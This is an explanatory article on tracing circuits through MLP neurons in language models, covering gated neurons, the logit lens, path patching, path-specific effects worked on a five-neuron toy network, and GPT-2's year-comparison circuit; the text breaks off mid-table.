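# How intermediate MLP neurons feed several output neurons in language models, and how to trace the paths

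## What an MLP neuron reads and writes

Circuit tracing is the attempt to explain one output of a neural network by the internal units that produced it and the connections between them. In a language model these units are often neurons, and even a mid-sized model has several hundred thousand. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the model's working state and then changes that state. A neuron in a middle layer usually gets its input from many earlier neurons, and its output reaches many later ones, so it is hard to establish that any single route carried the signal. Drawings of circuits tend to show a simpler chain, in which one neuron activates a second, the second activates a third, and the third raises the score of a word.

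A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it scores every possible next token. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer gives each token position a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each position separately.

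Neither part overwrites the vector. Both compute an update and add it on, so that after any layer

> residual stream = previous residual stream + attention output + MLP output

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. The sum starts as the token's embedding vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

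### From the plain neuron to the gated one

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. To say that it "reads" the residual stream means that it takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed weight vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is large and positive when the stream points the same way as the weight vector, near zero when the two are unrelated, and negative when they point opposite ways. To say that it "writes" means that it adds a multiple of a second fixed vector to the stream. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that is still a common test subject, that is nearly all there is to it (leaving out constant terms):

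> a = f(w_in · h), and the neuron adds a × w_out to the stream

Here h is the residual stream after a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size, f is a nonlinear function, and a is the neuron's activation. The simplest choice for f is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

Most recent models use a gated neuron, which has two reading vectors instead of one:

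> a = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h), and the neuron adds a × w_down to the stream

*Prox* (2026) describes this form, called SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted gated variant, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Google's Gemma models use the same form with GELU in place of SiLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, is x divided by 1 + e^(−x). For a large positive x it returns almost exactly x, and for a large negative x almost exactly zero. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 near x = −1.3.

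So the gate input, w_gate · h, sets how much of the up input, w_up · h, gets through. If the gate input is strongly negative, the neuron writes next to nothing whatever the up input is. The up input has no bend of its own and can take either sign, which leaves four cases. With invented inputs they come out like this:

| Gate input | Up input | SiLU of gate input | Activation | What the neuron adds |
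|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | a large multiple of w_down |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | a large multiple of the opposite vector |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | a small multiple of the opposite vector |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | a small multiple of w_down |

For a plain neuron, the texts with the highest activations give a fair first guess at what the neuron detects. For a gated neuron, a high activation doesn't show which row of the table applies, and different rows can have different triggers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that strong activations in gated models almost always have a positive gate input, while the up input is positive or negative about equally often. The paper therefore counts each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the up input.

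When the gate input g is large, SiLU returns roughly g, so the activation is roughly g × u, where u is the up input. This product changes fastest when h moves in the direction u × w_gate + g × w_up. If g and u are positive and similar in size, that direction is roughly w_up + w_gate. If u is negative instead, it is roughly w_up − w_gate. Since w_gate and w_up are close to perpendicular in the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, these two directions are also close to perpendicular. The same neuron can therefore respond to two nearly unrelated input directions, with exactly opposite outputs.

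Shabalin and Piotrowski consider only strong activations, so their account omits the two lower rows of the table. The behavior of at least one neuron suggests that this can miss something. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that records how often each sign combination occurs for every neuron of the open model OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens, along with the texts that give the extreme values. Gerstner and Schütze looked closely at neuron 9634 in the last layer. The vector it writes is close to the token "again", and both of its reading vectors point away from "again".

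On 67.7% of tokens, this neuron has a positive gate input and a negative up input. Activations there go as low as −5.12, and the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both inputs are positive, activations reach 3.48, and Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in them. Both inputs are negative on 17.34% of tokens. These include the texts where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once", but the activation never exceeds 1.58, so someone who ranked texts by activation alone would miss them. This is only one neuron, picked because its output was easy to read, and the evidence is weights and sample texts. Testing whether the model predicts "again" less often without those weak activations would require an intervention.

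The sign of a neuron's activation is partly a matter of convention, because flipping the signs of both w_up and w_down leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses the opposite convention for the same neuron, so the "again" contexts there have weakly *negative* activations. Both descriptions are correct. A claim that a neuron "activates positively on X" therefore means little unless one also knows which way the vector it writes points.

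### Every later neuron reads the same sum

A neuron adds its vector to the residual stream, which every later layer reads as a whole, so its output isn't directed to any particular recipient. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. A neuron in the tenth layer has 22 layers above it, so its vector enters the input of 315,392 later neurons at the same token position, each with two reading vectors. Later attention heads also read the vector and can carry it to other positions, and the unembedding matrix reads whatever remains of it after the last layer. Most of the dot products between the neuron's vector and the weights that read it will be tiny, but they will seldom be exactly zero. A neuron would need special weights to influence one later neuron and nothing else, so neurons normally feed several.

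*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) gives evidence of how much of this potential influence models use. The study examined every neuron in three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model, recording the contexts in which each neuron fires, its effect on the readers of later layers and its push on the next-token logits. Most neurons acted through later readers. Few had a visible effect on the logits, and most of those were in the last layers. The models were small and used plain GELU neurons, so the proportions may not hold for a large gated model.

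What a neuron writes is also somewhat related to what it reads. In Oh and colleagues' 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons wrote a vector pointing more against than along the direction that excites them, compared with half at initialisation. Such a neuron weakens the signal that activated it, so neurons in later layers that read the same direction receive less of it. Its own activation doesn't change, because it read the stream before its vector was added. In 12 gated models, by contrast, Gerstner and Schütze found that the written vector typically pointed somewhat along the w_up direction in the early-middle layers and turned against it only towards the end of the stack. By their fairly permissive cutoff (absolute cosine similarity above 0.5), a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B write substantially along a direction they also read, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11.

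The disagreement may be due to architecture. Gerstner and Schütze point out that earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, also found the signal-reducing neurons in early layers. Either way, when a hypothetical "Dallas-detecting" neuron is active, later layers may receive less of the Dallas direction instead of more.

### How much one neuron gives another

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any later neuron splits into a sum as well. Call the earlier neuron i and the later one j. The direct contribution of i to one of j's inputs is

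> a_i × (w_down,i · w_in,j)

where w_in,j stands for either of j's reading vectors, w_gate or w_up. The first factor is how active neuron i is on this text. The second depends only on the weights and measures how far the vector that i writes lines up with a vector that j reads. In a gated model every pair of neurons has two such numbers, and they can differ in sign.

The formula assumes that the normalisation divisor is fixed. Before a layer reads the stream, the normalisation step divides it by its overall size, which depends on everything in the stream, including neuron i's vector. Removing i therefore changes every reader's input slightly, even for readers whose weights are perpendicular to what i wrote. Arora and colleagues avoid this by freezing the divisor at its value on the actual text. Once the divisor and any learned scaling are folded into the weights, the contributions of all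 earlier neurons, all attention heads and the embedding add up exactly to j's input. When i and j are at different token positions, an attention head connects them. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention pattern too, which makes the head a fixed linear map that can be inserted in the middle of the dot product.

How much a contribution to j's input changes j's activation depends on what else has been written to the stream. Suppose that neuron i adds 2 to j's gate input and subtracts 1 from its up input. If everything else in the stream gives j a gate input of 1 and an up input of 3, then i raises j's activation from 2.19 to 5.72. If everything else gives a gate input of −6 and the same up input of 3, the same contribution moves the activation from −0.04 to −0.14, so it stays near zero.

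The weight factor on its own is even weaker evidence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) took the 100 neurons with the strongest weight coupling into GPT-2's induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence) and replaced their activations with their averages, which removed less than 1% of the model's gain from induction. The formula also covers only the direct contribution, the part that passes through no other MLP neuron. Neuron i may also affect j through a third neuron, and separating these routes requires path-specific effects, which the five-neuron example will work out.

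### Gate, intermediate and output are roles

Three terms for neurons recur in work on tracing, each describing a neuron's role on a given task. An *output neuron* affects the result mainly through the direct effect of its written vector on the token scores. An *intermediate neuron* affects the result at least partly by changing later neurons, and it is a *shared intermediate* if it contributes to more than one later neuron, output token or task. The activation of a *gate neuron* determines whether later units act. A neuron can have two of these roles at once, or be an output neuron on one text and an intermediate neuron on another. The architecture's only restriction is that a neuron in the last layer cannot be an intermediate, since no later neuron reads what it writes.

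A gate neuron is different from a gate projection. The gate projection is the weight vector w_gate, which every neuron in a gated MLP has, along with w_up and w_down, whatever its role. A gate neuron is a neuron that controls other neurons. In a gated MLP, it can do this through their gate inputs or their up inputs. A model such as GPT-2 can contain gate neurons even though it has no gate projections.

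The output role was the first of these that researchers could identify from the weights with some confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) multiplied each neuron's written vector by the unembedding matrix and examined the distribution of the resulting scores over the vocabulary. For most neurons the distribution is unremarkable, but for a few it has heavy tails, meaning that a small set of tokens score far above or below the rest. The paper calls these prediction neurons when the outlying scores are positive and suppression neurons when they are negative. It compares neurons like these, which carry out an action rather than only representing something, to motor neurons in the body.

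### The logit lens, and a neuron for " an"

That multiplication is a form of the logit lens, which began as a way to inspect the whole residual stream partway up the stack: multiply it by the unembedding matrix early and see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Applied to a single neuron, the lens gives the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token t:

> a × (w_down · u_t)

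where u_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and the final normalisation is again held fixed. It is the neuron-to-neuron formula with a token in the place of the later neuron. Oh and colleagues refine it slightly. They subtract the written vector's mean, apply the final normalisation's learned scaling, and in some versions remove up to eight of the unembedding matrix's leading directions before they look at the top and bottom tokens. With a gated neuron one has to look at both ends of the list, since a negative activation pushes up the tokens at the bottom.

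An early worked example, from a 48-hour interpretability hackathon, examined how GPT-2 Large predicts "an" instead of "a" when the choice depends on a word it has not produced yet. The investigators used a prompt about picking an apple, for which the model gave " an" (a single token that includes the leading space) a probability of 64%. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer and plotted the gap between the logits of " an" and " a". The gap moved towards " a", the more common word, through the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31.

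In an activation patching experiment, replacing "apple" with "lemon" in the prompt made the model predict " a" instead of " an". The lemon prompt was then run again with one component's activation restored to its value from the apple prompt. The score is the fraction of the original logit gap between " an" and " a" that this recovers. Restoring the whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of the gap, and restoring only its neuron 892 recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no net effect on the choice.

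The weights also link neuron 892 to " an", because the vector it writes has a far larger dot product with " an" than any other neuron's vector has. Over a sample of about 10 million tokens, " an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The neuron also promotes " An", "An" and "an", and a neuron in layer 28 that the same search found for " though" promotes " however" as well. One neuron can affect several tokens because the vector it writes has a dot product with every row of the unembedding matrix, just as it has with every later neuron's input weights.

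In the lens results, layer 31 appeared responsible for the whole switch to " an", but patching it restored only half. The investigators guessed that on the lemon prompt a later MLP, in layer 33, adds a good deal to " a", which a patch at layer 31 hardly changes. They did not test this. One reader of the write-up raised a separate question. The lens gave about 1.5 logits for layer 31, and the reader took the neuron's share to be about 0.4 and asked where the other 1.1 had gone. The two figures can't be subtracted, because the first is in logits and the plots for individual neurons show the recovered fraction.

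Part of the trouble is that the lens measures a direct effect, while the patch measures a total effect, because the model recomputes every later layer after the change. The investigation also included only a brief look at what feeds neuron 892. Patching the attention layers suggested that information about "apple" reaches the final position around layer 26, but the investigation did not explain how the model gets from "apple" to "the next word starts with a vowel".

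That question could not have been answered with the logit lens, which shows only direct effects. Suppose an earlier neuron helps to produce " an" by activating neuron 892. The vector it writes must align with neuron 892's reading vector but need not resemble any token, so the lens might return a meaningless list of tokens even though the prediction depends on that earlier neuron. The lens can also overstate a neuron's effect by showing a strong push towards a token that later layers cancel. This is why Oh and colleagues compare the lens reading with the effect of removing the neuron.

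## A five-neuron network worked by hand

An invented network lets us check the logit lens and ablation against known wiring when they disagree about a neuron, which we can't do in a real model. The network below has four neurons at a single token position, and we add a fifth at the end. All five are plain ReLU neurons, there is no attention or normalisation, and the table lists every connection.

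| Unit | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | depends on the text | 1 |
| M | ReLU(2G) | 2 |
| O1 | ReLU(M + G − 1) | 2 |
| O2 | ReLU(M − 1) | 1 |
| Logit A | 3 × O1 + 2 × O2 | 8 |
| Logit B | 4 × O2 | 4 |

The "− 1" in O1 and O2 sets a threshold, so each neuron stays at zero until its inputs add up to more than 1. G is a gate neuron, because when G is 0 every other value is 0 too. M is a shared intermediate, and O1 and O2 are output neurons. The network gives token A a higher logit than token B, and G reaches logit A by three routes: G→O1, G→M→O1 and G→M→O2.

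### Removing M, then cutting its connections

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with zero or an average value and recomputing everything after it. Setting M to 0 gives O1 = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and O2 = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so logit A falls from 8 to 0. G also feeds O1 directly, and that connection still supplies 1 after the ablation, but O1's threshold cancels it. The fall to 0 therefore doesn't prove that G acts on A only through M.

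A finer test is to cut one connection at a time. Cutting M→O1 means computing O1 with M set to 0 while O2 still receives M = 2.

| Intervention | O1 | O2 | Logit A | Logit B | Change in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | |
| Ablate M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Cut M→O1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Cut M→O2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Cut G→O1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| Double M | 4 | 3 | 18 | 12 | +10 |

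The three cuts lower logit A by 6, 2 and 3, a total of 11, although A can fall by only 8. The total is too high because of O1's threshold. O1 receives 2 from M and 1 from G, but its activation is only 2, so the two cuts together count 3 units of lost activation when O1 had only 2. The unit counted twice is worth 3 in logit A, and 11 − 3 = 8. Without the ReLUs, nothing would be counted twice. Turning G off would lower A from 8 to −5, and the three routes would contribute 6, 4 and 3, which add up to the full drop of 13.

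Neurons in real language models overlap in a similar way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose groups of 12 MLP neurons in small open models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. Each test question, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", took two steps to answer. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

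Doubling M raises logit A to 18, but it also triples logit B, from 4 to 12, so amplifying M to steer the network towards A would also promote B. Whether O2 supports A depends on the measure. Cutting M→O2 lowers logit A by 2, which suggests that O2 supports A. But it also lowers logit B by 4, so A's lead over B grows from 4 to 6, and by that measure O2 works against A.

The result also depends on the value that replaces M. If M were close to 2 on almost every text, replacing it with its average would leave A at 8, while replacing it with zero would still bring A down to 0. Yavuz found a group of neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on a task where the model had to pick the right capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Giving the same 12 neurons their values from other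 capital questions also barely changed the lead. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the answer depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about the particular country.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

The *total effect* of a unit is the change in the target when the unit changes and the network recomputes everything after it. Relative to zero, the total effects on logit A are 8 for G, 8 for M, 6 for O1 and 2 for O2. These are not shares of the output, because a signal that passes from G through M to O1 is counted once for each of those neurons. They add up to 24, three times the logit.

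A *direct effect* leaves out anything that passes through another neuron. To measure G's direct effect on O1, we hold M at 2 and set G to 0 for O1 alone. O1 drops from 2 to 1, so the direct effect is 1, compared with a total effect of 2. The direct effects of G and M on logit A are both zero, since neither connects to it directly. A logit lens applied to M would therefore show nothing, although ablating M removes all of A. Such interventions take a lot of compute in full-size models because, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out, each component needs a separate run.

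Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which units the experimenter holds fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching, freezes the other attention heads when it measures one head's effect on another, but recomputes the MLPs. The effects it measures between heads can therefore include paths through MLP neurons. If M were recomputed in the same way, G's "direct" effect on O1 would be 2.

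The values at which the other neurons are held also matter. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, distinguish a controlled direct effect, with the other variables held at constant values, from a natural one, with the other variables held at the values they would have had if nothing had changed. The G→O1 connection adds 3 to logit A when M is held at its natural value of 2, but nothing when M is held at 0, because G alone cannot bring O1 above its threshold.

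A *path-specific effect* is the part of the effect that runs along a chosen route or set of routes, with all other routes left at their reference state. A drawing such as G → M → O1 → A is implicitly meant to describe this quantity.

### Why M would need two values at once

To switch off only the path G→M→O1, we have to compute O1 with M at 0, as if G were off, and O2 with M at 2. But M has only one value in any run of the network, so no setting of G or M can do this.

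Avin and colleagues identified this difficulty in medical statistics and named a variable in M's position a *recanting witness*, because it behaves as if the cause had one value along one path and a different value along another. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading to treatment with antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to know AZT's effect on survival if antibiotic treatment stayed as it would have been without AZT. The calculation needs pneumonia's value with AZT for the direct path to survival and its value without AZT for the path through antibiotics, but both values can't be observed in the same patient. Headaches, another side effect, don't create this problem because in the model they affect survival only through painkillers.

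More data would not help, as Avin and colleagues show with two small models. Each has a treatment, a yes-or-no response and three equally common types of patient. The treatment changes the response of all three types in one model and of only one type in the other. In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients respond, so every possible experiment gives the same results. But when Avin and colleagues added a final outcome to each model and calculated a path-specific quantity through the response, they got a probability of 0 in one and 1/6 in the other.

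They proved that, in models without hidden common causes, experiments can determine the path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses this condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. The arrow from G to M breaks the rule because it would have to carry "G is on" for O2 and "G is off" for O1. Avin and colleagues also mention that linear models don't have this problem. In a linear model, a route's effect is the product of the weights along it, whatever the other routes are doing, which is why the version without ReLUs gave unambiguous effects of 6, 4 and 3.

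### One copy of M for each route

Unlike with a patient, we can run a neural network twice on the same input. We record M = 2 with G at 1, and M = 0 with G at 0. In a third run, we give one recorded value to O1 and the other to O2, as we did by cutting M→O1 in the table above. Because we have recorded both values of M, we know exactly how they are related.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turn this into a general procedure. Wherever several later units read the same unit, they copy it, along with everything that feeds it, so that each reader has its own copy. The network unrolls into a tree with one copy of the input for every path. Copying M and G in the worked example gives

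> logit A = 3 × ReLU(2g₂ + g₁ − 1) + 2 × ReLU(2g₃ − 1)

where g₁ is the copy of G on the route G→O1, g₂ the copy on G→M→O1 and g₃ the copy on G→M→O2. With all three copies equal, this is the original network. Setting them separately gives eight cases:

| G→O1 | G→M→O1 | G→M→O2 | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | off | 3 | 0 |
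| off | off | on | 2 | 4 |
| on | on | off | 6 | 0 |
| on | off | on | 2 | 4 |
| off | on | on | 5 | 4 |
| on | on | on | 8 | 4 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the output of the unrolled network is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. We can therefore compute the quantity that the medical trial could not measure, but the table shows that its value depends on which other routes are on. Turning on G→M→O1 alone raises A from 0 to 3, while turning it off alone lowers A from 8 to 2, a drop of 6. Both are correct measurements of the same route. The gains from turning on each route alone add up to 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, which is 3 less than the total of 8, whereas the drops from cutting each route alone added up to 3 more than the total. The missing 3 appears only when G→O1 and G→M→O1 are both on.

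Switching the routes off one after another and recording each drop can make the parts add up. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) does this in its basic definition. In the order G→O1, G→M→O1, G→M→O2, the drops are 3, 3 and 2. In the order G→M→O1, G→O1, G→M→O2, they are 6, 0 and 2. Both orders total 8, but the direct connection's share falls from 3 in the first to 0 in the second. In the statistical setting, two of the four effects in that paper's graph also cannot be identified without stronger assumptions, because they need the witness to take two values.

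A path-specific number thus describes an edited network. When g₂ is on and g₁ is off, O1 receives M = 2 and G = 0, which never happens in the original network because M is always twice G. O1's response is still well defined, but we may not learn much from it about how O1 behaves on inputs that do occur. Researchers working on language models reduce this problem by taking the "off" values from a second, similar prompt instead of using zero.

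Full unrolling is impractical because each block that reads the residual stream and adds to it doubles the number of paths. A model with 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, has 2⁶⁴ paths even before splitting the blocks into heads and neurons. Researchers instead name a few important paths, feed all the others from the second prompt and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues express the result as a proportion explained, where 100% means no change. Testing the claim that only G→M→O1 matters gives an A of 3 instead of 8, so the proportion explained is 37.5%.

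They tried this on the standard account of induction heads, in a two-layer model that has attention but no MLPs. In that account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and a second-layer head uses the marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The account was right about which heads took part, but keeping only the paths it describes explained just 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. The figure rose to 73.5% when they added routes through other first-layer heads, matches on several preceding tokens, and one head's general tendency to repeat earlier words.

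Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, an earlier method that uses the same kind of unrolled network. In causal scrubbing, researchers also specify what each unit represents, then test this by replacing the unit's value with its value on other inputs for which that representation should be the same. Path patching doesn't require them to specify what units represent, and each test needs only two inputs. Researchers have used it on larger models too. For example, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses it to trace how GPT-2 Small compares years.

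### Several valid circuits for one behavior

Suppose the behavior to explain is only that A outscores B. This happens in four of the table's eight cases, and any of those four sets of routes would count as a circuit that reproduces the behavior. All four include G→M→O1, so the smallest circuit is unique here, though in trained networks several circuits can tie for smallest.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Starting from the network, they looked for subnetworks, or circuits, that reproduce its behavior and then for ways to read each circuit as logic gates. Starting from candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network that could implement them. For one XOR network,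 they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, and 159 valid mappings from algorithms to the network. In a further test with images of handwritten digits, they counted 3,209 circuits. All of these explanations passed the tests that interpretability researchers normally use. They leave open whether having so many explanations is a problem, since an explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behavior might be good enough without being the only one.

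Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal. The follow-up papers accept that circuits need not be unique but disagree about what that implies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an automated search called ACDC. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC as working backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one connection, measures the change in a chosen score, deletes the connection if the change is below a threshold, and moves upstream. On the worked network, with logit A as the score and a threshold of 2.5, ACDC would delete O2's connection to A and keep both routes through O1.

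Bayat Makou and colleagues had Pythia models copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were and repeated each circuit search three times, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found circuits that functioned differently in those models. The circuits' units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so two circuits that looked the same could still have used different neurons.

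*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It therefore seems necessary to test, in each case, whether two circuits for one behavior describe the same mechanism, by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

The strictness of the test also affects how good a circuit looks. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every outgoing connection of any unit in the circuit, not only the connections that the search selected. For the single route G→M→O1 in the worked network, keeping only the route's own connections gives A = 3. Keeping every connection that leaves G, M or O1 restores G→O1 and raises A to 6, which doubles the circuit's apparent quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

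The best neuron-level evidence is a pilot study by Yavuz. It built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 "Lion King" neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". That model was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz tested for the same kind of effect in three smaller models. He gave 12 neurons the activations they had on the easier question of who the main character is. The model's preferred answer switched to the intermediate answer, the main character, in 28 of 32 cases, and it never switched when random neurons were used instead. The full group was seldom needed, and the smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could switch the answer alone.

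Such alternatives were more common when the model's answer had a smaller lead. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in only 4 of 13 cases above it, though Yavuz chose that threshold after seeing some of the results. A small lead is easy to overturn, so many different subsets of neurons are enough to do it. The number of alternative groups therefore depends partly on how close the decision was, and not only on how the model is wired.

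### A backup neuron and four separate claims

The fifth neuron, K, computes ReLU(2G − M) and adds 3 × K to logit A. In the normal run K is ReLU(2 − 2) = 0, so adding it leaves both logits unchanged, and ablating it has no effect. Ablating M raises K to 2, which adds 6 to A. A now falls from 8 to 6 instead of to 0, although M contributes as much to the intact run as it did before K was added. Holding K at 0 while ablating M brings A down to 0, which shows that K was compensating for M. According to Yavuz, McGrath and colleagues described this in language models as the Hydra effect. The case of a model recalling which sport an athlete plays includes a measurement of it.

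With K in place, four claims about M that can sound alike have different answers.

"M is necessary for A" is a claim about what happens to A when M is missing and the rest of the network reacts. The claim was true of the four-neuron network but is false of the five-neuron one, where A keeps 6 of its 8 points without M. Researchers test necessity by starting from the normal run and corrupting the unit, which they call noising.

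Testing whether M is sufficient for A takes the reverse experiment, called denoising, which starts from a run with G off and restores M to 2. Then O1 = 1 and O2 = 1, so A is 5 and B is 4. M alone is enough for A to win but not for A's full score. The patch that restored neuron 892 and recovered half of the " an" logit gap was a test of this kind. Tests of necessity and sufficiency can rank explanations differently on the same data. Jantsch and colleagues scored several methods for finding the important words in a prompt, using factual completions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A simple method based on last-layer attention was slightly better than their own method at finding words whose removal destroyed the prediction (5.26 against 5.79, where lower is better). The simple method was much worse at finding words that could sustain the prediction alone (24.83 against 33.88, where higher is better).

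Supporting the claim that the connection M→O1 carries the effect requires intervening on only that connection. Cutting it still lowers O1 by 6, with or without K, because K still receives M's normal value. This is good evidence that the connection matters in the normal run, but it doesn't show how much the other connections contribute. The 6 also includes 3 that is shared between M's input to O1 and G's input to O1.

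The hardest claim to support is that no other route carries the effect. For G→M→O1 the claim is false, because that route alone gives A only 3 points. Even a perfect score would not prove it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, for example, any three reproduce the result every time, so a circuit of three looks complete even though the other two do the same work. Removing the three doesn't reveal the other two if the replacement values make the three vote the opposite way, because the other two are then outvoted. Finding them requires testing other groups of three. Yavuz could test every group because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, but 40 neurons would have more than a trillion.

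## Comparing years in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it nearly always continues with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behavior back from the logits through four MLPs to the attention heads that read the first year. They then examined the individual neurons in one MLP.

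### The task and the "01" prompts

The researchers generated 10,000 sentences from one template, varying the start year and the noun (such as "war", "siege" or "pilgrimage"). GPT-2 splits a year like 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32". The last two digits of the start year, YY, therefore have their own token position, and the answer is a single token. The researchers left out years that GPT-2 treats as one token, such as 1700.

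Their main score was

> probability difference = total probability of years after YY − total probability of years up to and including YY

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% out of a possible 100%. A model that always answered "99" would also do well on this score, so a second score measures the probability of YY + 1 minus the probability of YY − 1. That model would get almost zero on it, while GPT-2 averaged 6.0%.

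Each sentence also had a counterfactual version with the start year changed to 01. A component that promotes years after 32 on the original prompt should promote years after 01 on the changed one, including the wrong answers 02 to 32. If replacing a component's output with its output on the 01 prompt lowers the score, that component was carrying information about the start year. The test can't detect components that have the same effect on both prompts, such as promoting two-digit numbers in general.

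### Patching backwards from the logits

To patch the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits, the researchers recorded MLP 10's output on the 01 prompt. They then ran the original prompt and used the recorded output only when calculating the logits, while layer 11 still received the normal output. Ablating MLP 10 would have changed the input to both the logits and layer 11. The drop in the score caused by the patch is a path-specific effect, like those in the five-neuron network.

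They started at the logits and worked backwards, testing each component in turn at the final token position on a smaller set of 490 sentences.

| Step | Routes patched for each component C | Components that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C → logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11, and head 1 of layer 9 |
| 2 | C → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| 3 | C → MLP 10 → logits and C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits, together | MLPs 8 and 9 |
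| 4 | C → MLP 9, then on to the logits directly and through MLPs 10 and 11 | MLP 8 and head 1 of layer 9 |
| 5 | C → MLP 8, then on to the logits directly and through MLPs 9, 10 and 11 | six heads in layers 5 to 8 |

The first step covered all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Their outputs and the token embedding add up to the final residual stream, so the search could not miss a direct contributor. Step 3 required patching two routes at once because MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11. The number of routes doubles with each earlier MLP, to four for MLP 9 and eight for MLP 8.

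The search had to reach attention heads because an MLP receives input only from its own token position, and the start year is several tokens earlier. The circuit's heads attend from the final position to the start-year token. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the top token was the start year. The heads therefore seem to copy the start year to the final position, where the MLPs use it to make later years more likely. In an appendix, the researchers traced the heads' inputs back to MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer-0 heads.

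### Direct effects and effects through later MLPs

The researchers then patched each MLP's direct route to the logits and its routes through later MLPs separately. The table gives the drop in performance.

| MLP | Direct route patched | Routes through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

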